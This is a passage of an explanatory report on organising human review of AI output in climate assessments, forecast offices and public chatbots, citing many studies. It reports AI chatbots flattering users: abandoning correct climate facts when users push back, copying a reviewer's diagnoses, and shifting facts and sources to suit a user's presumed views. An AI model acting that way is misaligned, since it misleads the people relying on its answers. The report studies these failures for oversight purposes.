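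This doesn't mean that hiding sources makes people more careful, because the sidebar and the list below the answer already displayed an extract from each source, which people could look at without opening anything. People also varied widely around the averages. For the list behind a button, the standard deviation of the reading time was 136 seconds, twice the average, so a few keen readers probably did much of the reading.

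The layouts had no significant effect on trust. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, and with the sidebar, grades rose as the assistant supplied more citations. When there were few citations, grades were lower with the sidebar than with the list behind a button, perhaps because the sidebar divided people's attention. Based on He and Liu's estimates, grades would be equal for the two layouts at very roughly 20 citations over the whole conversation. A sidebar may therefore suit a long literature summary better than a brief answer with three links.

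He and Liu planted no errors, so it is unclear whether the extra reading would have caught any. The reading time was also far too short for proper verification. With the list behind a button, people saw about 26 citations on average, used five in their essays and spent 69 seconds reading sources. At two minutes each, just confirming that five references exist and have the right details would take ten minutes.

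## Organising expert review so that errors are caught

An agency that can't rely on staff to notice a model's mistakes has to assign someone to look for them. It must decide who reviews the output, whether reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, how much they read, what they may reject and who settles disputes. If it chooses badly, an expert may approve a text that nobody has examined carefully.

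### When a person and a model do worse together

An expert working with an AI system may do worse than one of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI than language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

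When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. One team of researchers, for example, used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

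An agency should choose reviewers by the subject of each passage. An oceanographer may improve a model's paragraph on ocean currents but leave its paragraph on crop insurance no better, or even make it worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 below without the outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. But the results agree with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand, and this makes a large mistake less likely.

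Researchers found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but they didn't test whether dividing the work caused the improvement. Dividing the work is still a sensible way to organise review. A model could compare every number in a draft with its source table while experts judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

These averages don't justify dropping the human reviewer. They give a trivial mistake the same weight as one that leads to a town being flooded, and they come from tasks whose results researchers could score. But they are a reason to measure how well the model, the reviewer and the two together perform before assuming that the reviewer's approval helps.

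### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers are worse at catching a model's mistakes when they see its answer first. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people working without help were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong. When they first saw three possible answers from the model, with reasons, that share fell to 20.6%.

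Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because the help also prevented mistakes on items the model got right. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the model's errors. The comparison wasn't controlled, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall in corrections.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but it isn't enough on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical research, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real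 systems, so the drop would probably be smaller in a clinic. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found that showing people a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence they needed before deciding. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

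However, a medical trial found no clear advantage in having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was at least as good as the doctors on these cases, so following it usually helped. Judging first matters more when the review is meant to find the model's errors.

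The trial also showed that the model can copy the reviewer. Although it had instructions to analyse each case independently, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it could see them, compared with only 3% when it went first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask in a new chat, without pasting in her own notes.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what an AI assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences written by Gemini with help from an AI fact-checker. When the fact-checker was wrong, seeing its verdict and reasoning made people less accurate. Seeing only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences it had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. Once people had more practice, the quotations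 no longer helped, and seeing verdicts with reasons and a confidence score made people less accurate overall.

A reasonable procedure is for reviewers to read the sources and write down their verdicts before opening the model's answer. If the agency keeps their verdicts from before and after they see the answer, it can later check how often reviewers changed their minds and whether they were right to.

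### Estimating how many errors remain

When two people review the same text separately, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose Reviewer A finds 12 errors in a report on drought and Reviewer B finds 10, including 8 that A also found. Together they have found 14 different errors.

B found 8 of A's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If B found two-thirds of all the errors in the report, then B's 10 are two-thirds of the total:

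12 × 10 / 8 = 15

About one error therefore remains, but with numbers this small, the total could easily be 17, which would leave three. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers rely on the same AI summary, because they look in the same places and their lists overlap more. Suppose the report contains 25 errors, 15 in passages the summary covers and 10 in a groundwater appendix it leaves out. Both reviewers concentrate on what the summary mentions. A finds 12 of the 15 errors there and B finds 10, so by chance they would share about 8. Together they have found about 14 different errors. The formula still gives a total of 15, which implies that one error remains when 11 actually do.

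Even without a summary, the estimate of total errors can be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. It can also be too high. If A checks mainly the statistics and B mainly the hydrology, only 2 errors might appear on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 60. The method works best when both reviewers look for the same kinds of error and neither has seen the other's notes.

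### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of errors (30% of 30%), so together they will catch 91%.

Shared blind spots remove most of the gain from a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 of every 100 errors, but 25 are in places where neither looks. Each then finds 70 of the other 75, and together they find almost all 75. The second reviewer therefore adds less than 5 percentage points, instead of the 21 expected if the two missed errors independently.

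The same calculation works for any degree of similarity. If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the share of errors that both miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 + *r* × 0.3 × 0.7

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and models' errors, and 0.60 between the errors of two different models. Their tasks were not climate reviews, so the middle rows of the table are only a rough guide.

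| How similar the reviewers' misses are | Errors they catch together |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (0) | 91% |
| As similar as a person's and a model's (0.41) | 82% |
| As similar as two models' (0.60) | 78% |
| A quarter of errors hidden from both (0.78) | 75% |
| Identical (1) | 70% |

On these figures, a person and a model make a better pair than two models. Two people can also be too similar, for example if they trained in the same group or used the same chatbot to prepare. An agency that can afford only two reviewers should choose people who would start from different papers, and keep them from discussing the draft until both have handed in their lists.

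### More text than hours

Review also fails when there is too much to read. In AR6, each working group's report was 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, according to the IPCC background paper. The report on cutting emissions drew about 54,000 comments over its two rounds of outside review. In a report with 15 chapters, that would average 3,600 per chapter. If the review editors spent two minutes on each comment and the authors' reply, one chapter would take 120 hours, or a 40-hour week for each of three editors.

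AI can make reviewers' workload grow faster by helping people write more. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that submissions to ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, doubled from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026. The article doesn't establish how much of the increase was due to AI.

Reviewers who can't read everything should read part of it properly, for example only the passages where a model's confidence is low. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. When people took over the 15% of sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could also see the AI's evidence.

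Having reviewers concentrate on the passages about which a model is least confident works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which an agency has to test on its own texts. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, using confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the answers of whichever was more accurate overall. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the passages about which the model was confident.

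The sign-off should record what each person read and checked. An entry such as "Read chapters 2 and 4, checked 40 claims against their sources, did not read the appendix" is much more useful than "approved", because the agency can see whether anyone has read the appendix.

### Approval by default

A reviewer who runs out of time may approve a passage by not objecting. In a legal experiment described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to check whether each case met a list of requirements, and the website was designed to mark any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied. Many office procedures work the same way. For instance, a draft may count as accepted if nobody comments by Friday.

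Reviewers can also assume that a passage is correct because a model hasn't flagged it. In a small medical study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening specialists read scans with and without AI prompts. They typically caught 71% of the cancers that the software failed to mark when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. The researchers had chosen many difficult cases, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, someone reviewing a draft in which a model has highlighted doubtful claims should expect to read the rest less carefully.

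People don't always defer to algorithms, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites several studies in which judges often overruled an algorithm. In one randomized trial, judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Judges may be willing to overrule algorithms because they have clear authority to disagree and must answer for their decisions.

Reviewers of climate reports should have the authority to reject a single claim, a confidence rating or the whole draft. A passage that nobody has reviewed should be left out of the report or be labelled as unreviewed. If reviewers can only suggest changes, a busy author may accept the spelling corrections and leave a false claim of consensus in place.

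Someone also has to settle disputes. In the IPCC, authors decide how to respond to each comment, and review editors advise them on contentious issues. A smaller organisation could name a specialist who didn't write the draft, ask her to decide within a week, and leave out the disputed claim until she does. She shouldn't let a chatbot decide, since models often agree with whoever argues more insistently. If the two sides disagree because the science is unsettled, the report should describe the disagreement.

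### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers now have a model write their reviews, and the best figures on this come from machine-learning conferences. One analysis, cited in *Local AI pre-screening*, estimated that AI had written 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference in full. Such estimates depend on software that recognises AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that its detector may not work equally well on text from every model, and that it probably misses many reviews that people wrote with some help from AI.

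ICML instead put hidden marks in the papers it sent out, to reveal when a reviewer had used a language model. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. The 1% is probably a minimum, since a reviewer could avoid detection by retyping passages.

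AI-written reviews are a problem even when each one is competent. *Local AI pre-screening* cites an analysis of 11,000 of them, in which the models' ratings were more positive than people's and varied less. If both reviewers of the drought report paste it into the same chatbot, their reviews will miss many of the same errors. The errors they list will also overlap heavily, so the formula's estimate of how many remain undetected will be close to zero.

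AI can still improve reviews that people write themselves. In a trial at ICLR 2025 with over 20,000 reviews, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and the revised versions were clearer and more useful to authors. An agency could allow such help after reviewers have submitted their own notes, and keep those notes.

Nobody seems to have measured how many comments on climate assessments come from AI. Researchers can look for signs of AI in the comments on AR7 once the IPCC publishes them.

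### Who ends up making the judgements

The IPCC workshop paper warned that judgement might pass to the people most comfortable with AI tools. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* describes a possible future in which authors become checkers and managers of AI agents rather than writers. It predicts that some authors in rich countries will struggle with advanced features, while authors elsewhere may gain a lot from basic translation and writing help. Skill with the tools therefore won't necessarily follow the usual divide between rich and poor countries.

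These are scenarios, and no study appears to have measured the shift in a real assessment. The closest evidence is from CLINB, where the most active editors were not the best judges. A team that lets its most active editors decide what goes into a chapter may therefore reach weaker conclusions.

A team can name the specialist responsible for each section before work starts and let only that person approve changes to its findings. Someone who is good with the language model can run searches for the specialist. The team can also check the editing history to see whose changes reached the final text, and ask why if, for example, an economist wrote most of the section on glaciers.

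### Whether experts lose their skills

Experts who rely on AI might become worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI is only one possible explanation.

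A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse once they stopped using it than before they started.

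The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The statistical uncertainty in the Norwegian trial allows for a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as big as the fall in Poland. AI also didn't help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Neither study provides much evidence about writing assessments, which takes months and involves a different kind of skill. A simple precaution is to have every reviewer assess a few passages a year without AI and compare the results over time. Junior staff may need more of this practice, because people who have only corrected a model's drafts might never learn to notice what a draft leaves out.

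### Whether AI drafting frees experts to review

Supporters of AI drafting counter that it frees experts to review, as Buck and colleagues suggested after the Atlantic study. A specialist who doesn't have to write ten pages of background can spend that time on the evidence.

The best support comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44% compared with the usual reading by two specialists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that came to light between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the radiologists saved time without missing more cancers.

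Climate assessment is probably less suited to this. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, while checking a conclusion about drought can take almost as much work as reaching it. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, also in Sánchez's review, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Climate assessment also has no equivalent of counting the cancers that appear later, unless an organisation tracks errors found after publication.

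Whether drafting with AI helps will also depend on how the agency uses the time it saves. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of the 150 most important claims in the drought report, they need 50 hours between them. If the model's draft saves 80 hours of writing, the agency can fit in a thorough review and still have 30 hours left, provided it reserves the reviewers' time before drafting begins. If it uses the 80 hours to produce a second report instead, the same reviewers will have twice as much to read.

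## Overseeing chatbots that answer the public and decision-makers

Expert review depends on someone reading a text before it goes out, which isn't possible with a public chatbot. A farmer who asks about frost gets an answer within seconds, and no expert sees it first. The people who run the chatbot can still do a lot, but only before anyone asks, by deciding how the chatbot works, or afterwards, by reading its answers.

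### How a climate chatbot works and where people can intervene

Most climate chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. The people who run one choose which documents it can search, and they write instructions that the language model receives with every question.

ChatClimate, from 2023, was one of the first climate chatbots. Its developers' blog post, *AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports*, describes two versions built on GPT-4. The "standalone" version answered only from the IPCC's AR6. The "hybrid" version could add information from GPT-4's training, but had instructions to tell the user which parts came from AR6 and to say when it couldn't find something. The team, which included several AR6 authors, put 13 questions to both versions and to GPT-4 without the reports, and judged the hybrid the most accurate overall.

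That test was small and run by the people who built the tool, and such tests can miss outdated answers. Asked when the world will reach 1.5°C of warming, all three gave 2030 to 2052, a range from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C. AR6's central estimate is the early 2030s, about ten years before the middle of that range. AR6 mentions the older range to make this comparison, so a search of AR6 can easily return it. Choosing good documents would not have prevented the mistake, but a test question paired with the current answer would have revealed it.

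ChatClimate has since been useful in later research. Muccione and colleagues used it in 2024 to study a chatbot's errors in interpreting IPCC text, and the questions in the 2025 CLINB benchmark came from its logs. Vaghefi, one of ChatClimate's developers, also worked on the claim checker Climinator.

Developers can also train a model on climate texts, as ClimateGPT's developers did in 2024. Such a model can still search documents, but what it learned in training is harder to correct. If someone finds an error in a report, the operator can remove the report from the document collection the same day, but a model trained on the report may repeat the error until someone retrains it.

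People can also intervene through refusal rules, which list the questions a chatbot must pass to a person, such as whether to evacuate or how high to build a wall. Strict rules have a drawback, because a user who gets a refusal may ask a general chatbot instead, which will almost certainly answer. It therefore helps to include a phone number or a link to the right map in the refusal.

Showing sources is useful even though few users open them, because the staff who review answers later need to know which passages the model received. When an answer is wrong even though the model received the right passage, the model misread it. If that passage was missing, the search or the document collection is at fault, and a better model won't help much.

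### Reading the logs

After launch, staff can read a sample of the conversations, with names and addresses removed. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary answers but is slow to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week and gives the same harmful answer in one conversation out of 500. If staff read 100 random conversations a week, their chance of seeing that answer in any one week is:

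1 − (499/500)^100 = 18%

After five weeks the chance is only 63%, and by then about 100 people have received the answer. Staff should therefore read some conversations at random and choose the rest by topic, starting with questions about floods, heat, fire and crops. They shouldn't rely on users' complaints to find errors, because people mostly notice answers that contradict what they already think.

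Users and outside experts also need a way to report errors, and someone has to be responsible for handling the reports. That person finds the cause, fixes it and adds the question to the test set, so that the next update doesn't bring the error back. They can then search the logs for other users who asked similar questions.

### Advice for farmers

General questions about the climate are easier than questions about what to do. Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering in Climate Adaptation for Agriculture*, tested models on the harder kind at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Experts wrote 50 questions, such as how to keep wheat production profitable in southeast Australia in 2050. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 each answered every question twice, once from memory and once with tools for searching the scientific literature, local weather records and climate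 projections, for a total of 300 answers.

Thirteen climate scientists and agronomists scored the answers from 0 to 3 on each of seven criteria. The table gives the average scores, first without the tools and then with them.

| Model | Scientific accuracy | Citations | Structure | All seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.23 → 1.59 | 0 → 0.78 | 2.75 → 2.19 | 1.80 → 1.98 |
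| GPT-4o | 1.29 → 1.41 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 2.41 → 2.07 | 1.74 → 1.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.44 → 1.48 | 0 → 1.07 | 2.53 → 2.03 | 1.86 → 1.79 |

Only Claude's gain in accuracy was statistically significant. Claude also used the tools best: 96% of its searches were appropriate, compared with 68% for Qwen. Qwen looked up the most climate data and often put irrelevant figures in its answers.

Only two of the 300 answers got a perfect score. The answers from memory had almost no citations, so they could not have scored full marks. Leaving them out gives a fairer figure of two out of 150, which is still very low. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

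The kinds of error may persist even as the scores change. Without the tools, answers were often too general to use, such as a prediction that a region would get warmer, with no figure. With the tools, answers became specific, but some were wrong. Claude reported a 79% fall in exports as a 79% fall in production. GPT-4o looked up maximum temperatures and reported them as averages. All the models treated single years in a projection as typical of the whole period, which climate scientists avoid because one simulated year may be unusually wet or dry. A farmer would have trouble spotting any of these errors because each answer contained a plausible number from a real source.

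Other answers matched their sources but were still poor advice. Like its source documents, Qwen recommended large-scale intensive farming to cope with climate change, but its answer did not address the farms' water use or the animals' welfare.

The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means that two experts rank the answers identically and 0 means no relationship, their average agreement was 0.13, and for accuracy it was slightly below zero. They agreed more about which answers were very good or very bad. They may have disagreed partly because they couldn't see the data the models had used, which also made them more suspicious of the detailed answers. An agency that asks experts to grade a chatbot should show them the data it used.

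A model judge would not have solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that models rated answers produced with tools about half a point higher than those produced without them, while the experts saw little difference. The models seem to have given higher scores for citations and figures without detecting when these were wrong.

Expert time was also scarce. Of 26 experts who offered to help, 13 dropped out, and the process took four months. A provider that updates its model every few months could easily release a new version before experts finish grading the old one.

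No farmers took part, so the study can't show what they would have done with the advice. A service could find out before launch by watching twenty farmers use the chatbot for a decision they face, then asking an agronomist whether each decision was reasonable. If the chatbot's answers lead half of them to sow in the wrong month, it has failed, even if the answers are accurate. The same test would work with city planners or emergency managers.

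### Forecast offices

Forecast offices publish quickly and under their own name, so an error reaches people with the authority of an official forecast. The map with the invented Idaho towns came from the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* dates it to Saturday, 3 January 2026. Mellen's Washington Post story, *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that the Weather Service confirmed the office had used generative AI for the base map. A spokeswoman said the office had quickly corrected the map, but the post with the wrong version stayed up until Monday, when the newspaper got in touch.

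In November, the Weather Service's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a graphic with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini. The agency did not confirm that AI had made the graphic. It told Mellen that its offices don't commonly use AI in public material, but that it doesn't prohibit this.

Anyone who knew the area would have caught the Idaho mistake at a glance. A meteorologist quoted in the story doubted that an office would use generative AI for a dangerous storm. That may be right, but it is an expectation, not a rule. A simple rule would be to take every map from an approved set and let AI change only the decoration. A second person could still check each place name against a list before the post goes out. That takes a minute, but an agency that has lost hundreds of employees in a year may struggle to find the time.

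Translating warnings is riskier than drawing maps, because the forecaster on duty may not be able to read the translation. In US forecasts, a "watch" means that dangerous weather is possible, and a "warning" means that it is happening or about to happen. If a translation confuses the two, people could stay at home when they should be moving to higher ground.

Warnings consist largely of standard sentences, so bilingual forecasters can approve translations in advance, and ordinary software can insert the place, time and water level. The model then has to translate only what is new, such as the name of a closed bridge, and someone who reads the language checks that part. If nobody on shift can do this, the office should send the approved sentences at once and add the rest later, because waiting for the complete warning could delay it until after the flood.

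Accuracy also differs between languages. According to Global Issues, models in the UNESCO and UCL tests from November 2026, which covered up to 33 models and 13 languages, answered climate questions with an average accuracy of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was therefore nearly twice that in English. These figures are for answering questions, not for translation, but they are a good reason to test a service in every language it offers.

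### Tests of general chatbots

Most people take their climate questions to ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar product, and will never use a chatbot built by climate scientists. Environmental agencies have no control over these products. People outside the companies that make them can oversee them mainly by testing them.

The largest such test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, defined as adding a viewpoint that wasn't in the source.

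They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

Leaving sourcing aside, 38% of the answers to "Is climate change getting better?" had a significant problem, making it one of the six questions with the worst results. The question is awkward because emissions policy may be improving while temperatures keep rising, and a good answer has to separate the two. Each question produced only about 90 answers, so the result is weak evidence about climate questions in general.

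The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because chatbots take readers away from them. They also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have made the sourcing worse. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37%.

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". That would also often be the best answer to questions about local flooding in 2041.

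For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see how their answers changed. The questions were about civic matters, not the climate. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated rules as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Planning and flood policy also differ between the UK's nations, so a council asking a chatbot about them could run into the same problem.

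Asking a chatbot once is not a fair test, whether the answer is good or bad, because its answers can vary. When a reporter asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about the climate three times in 2025, the emphasis differed each time, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. One answer was critical of extreme rhetoric on both sides. Another included the reasonable point that the planet will survive but farming and infrastructure are at risk.

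Testers also have to use the product that the public uses. After Full Fact ran another test, on false claims about images and wars, companies objected that the charity had reached their models through a developer channel. Google added that the models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims. The objection is fair, but outsiders can't easily meet it because the companies don't always reveal which version a user gets.

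A chatbot can be imperfect and still be better than the alternative. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. An agency that warns people against chatbots should consider what they will use instead.

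### When a user's views change the answer

A chatbot may give two people different answers because of what they said about themselves. The campaign group Global Witness tested this on ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 (*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, 2025). The testers introduced themselves either as someone who trusted scientists and vaccines or as someone who distrusted both and preferred online influencers. Neither introduction mentioned the climate. The testers then asked each chatbot the same seven questions.

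Meta AI gave both characters much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some known climate sceptics to the distrustful character, but stated the scientific consensus and warned that other scientists disputed the sceptics' claims. Grok's answers differed the most between the two characters. It recommended climate scientists to the trusting character and "climate truth-tellers" to the distrustful one. It also cited to the distrustful character a UN projection that net zero would cause a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030, but Global Witness could not find such a projection.

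The test was small, and Global Witness gives no scores or model versions, so the test can't show how often this happens. It does show that a chatbot can guess a user's views on the climate from unrelated opinions. Testers who ask every question from a fresh account without introducing themselves would miss this.

A chatbot can usefully adapt some of what it says to the user's interests, such as energy bills or birds, but the facts should stay the same. An agency can check whether they do by asking for the local rainfall projection after three different introductions, including one from a farmer who calls climate change a hoax, and comparing the numbers.

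Views that a user expresses later in the conversation can also affect accuracy. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy in the UNESCO and UCL tests fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disagreeing. With a drop of that size, a model that began with 90% of its answers right would end with 55% to 59%.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a procedure that an agency could copy. The researchers first record a model's answers in each language without pressure. They then ask again with pushback in the same language, such as "Most people disagree with that answer" or "I don't think that's right". Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the model was wrong from the start or changed a correct answer under pressure. Finally, they add a countermeasure, such as an instruction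 not to give in, and measure how much it helps.

Chatbots would also need to be tested in languages other than English. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the language of a question had a small or moderate effect on how often three models agreed with users. Measures against sycophancy in newer models seemed to work better in English and other widely used languages. Chatbots may therefore be most likely to confirm the mistakes of people whose languages already get the least accurate answers.

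An operator can reduce the problem by having the software search the documents again whenever a user objects, and instructing the model to change its answer only if it can quote a passage that supports the change. Users are sometimes right, so the chatbot shouldn't repeat its answer without checking.

### A curious reader and a flood planner

How much review an answer needs depends mostly on how someone will use it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot how high their river would rise in a "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The right answer is 4.5 metres, but the chatbot gives 4.2 metres, which is the level of the 50-year flood, with a 2% chance each year.

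Suppose a chatbot gives a resident and a planner a level for the 100-year flood that is 30 centimetres too low. The resident may soon forget the figure, but the planner builds a wall to that height. Over 50 years, the river has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of rising above a wall built to the correct level. For the lower wall, which the river has a 2% chance of topping each year, the chance is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Both figures assume that floods don't become more frequent, so the real chances are higher where the climate is making them so.

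A rough calculation shows how much checking is worth paying for:

value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × share of errors the check catches × chance an error does harm × cost of the harm

If one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches 70% of errors, and the agency would pay £1 to spare a resident a wrong figure, then checking an answer is worth 7p. At £30 an hour, 7p pays for about eight seconds of a reviewer's time. Nobody can check an answer in eight seconds, so reviewing such answers one by one costs more than it is worth.

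But if 20,000 people a year ask the same question, checking the answer is worth £1,400, which pays for nearly 47 hours of work. The agency can therefore afford to have an expert write and approve one good answer for the chatbot to give everyone who asks. It can use the chatbot's logs to find which questions are common enough to justify this.

For the planner, suppose raising the wall later would cost £2 million and there is a 5% chance that nobody else in the design process would notice the mistake. The check is then worth £7,000, or 100 hours of an engineer's time at £70 an hour. If a better model were wrong only once in a hundred answers, the check would still be worth £700, or ten hours. Comparing the figure with the official flood study takes perhaps one hour. These values are minimums because the calculation leaves out deaths and injuries.

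These amounts are invented, and an agency should replace them with its own, but moderate changes won't close the gap between the two cases. The agency can use the same reasoning to set the level of review for other users.

| Who uses the answer | What an error could lead to | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A curious reader | A wrong idea | Approved answers to common questions, and a sample of the rest |
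| A farmer choosing a wheat variety | A poor harvest | Agronomists test each crop and region before launch and read a larger sample |
| A family reading a flood warning | Injury or death | Someone who reads the language approves every new sentence before it goes out |
| A planner sizing a flood defence | Decades of extra risk, or millions spent on a wall that is too high | An engineer confirms every figure in the original source and signs for it |

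Planners should still take this step even when a model answers broad questions well. AI World describes a 2024 study in which Atkins and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how exposed 191 countries were to natural hazards. The answers broadly agreed with established indices for floods and cyclones, but agreed less well for droughts. A country-level flood rating doesn't help a planner decide how high to build a wall beside a particular river.

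The chatbot usually can't tell a curious resident from a planner, because they type the same words. It could ask what the figure is for, but a busy planner may not bother to explain. A safer design treats any question about a local flood level as if a planner had asked it. The chatbot explains what a 100-year flood is, links to the official flood map and names the office that holds the design figures, without giving a height of its own. The resident has to click once more, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the chatbot's figure of 4.2 metres ending up in the planner's drawings.

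## How unchecked errors spread and are corrected

An error in a published report can spread further than a wrong flood level in an engineer's drawings, which may affect only one wall. Other authors cite the report, search engines index it, and companies may train later language models on it. Reporters and researchers have documented the early steps well, but there is much less evidence for the last step, in which a model repeats an earlier model's error.

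Most of what is known is about invented references, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Wrong numbers and overstated findings may spread in the same way, but they are harder to trace.

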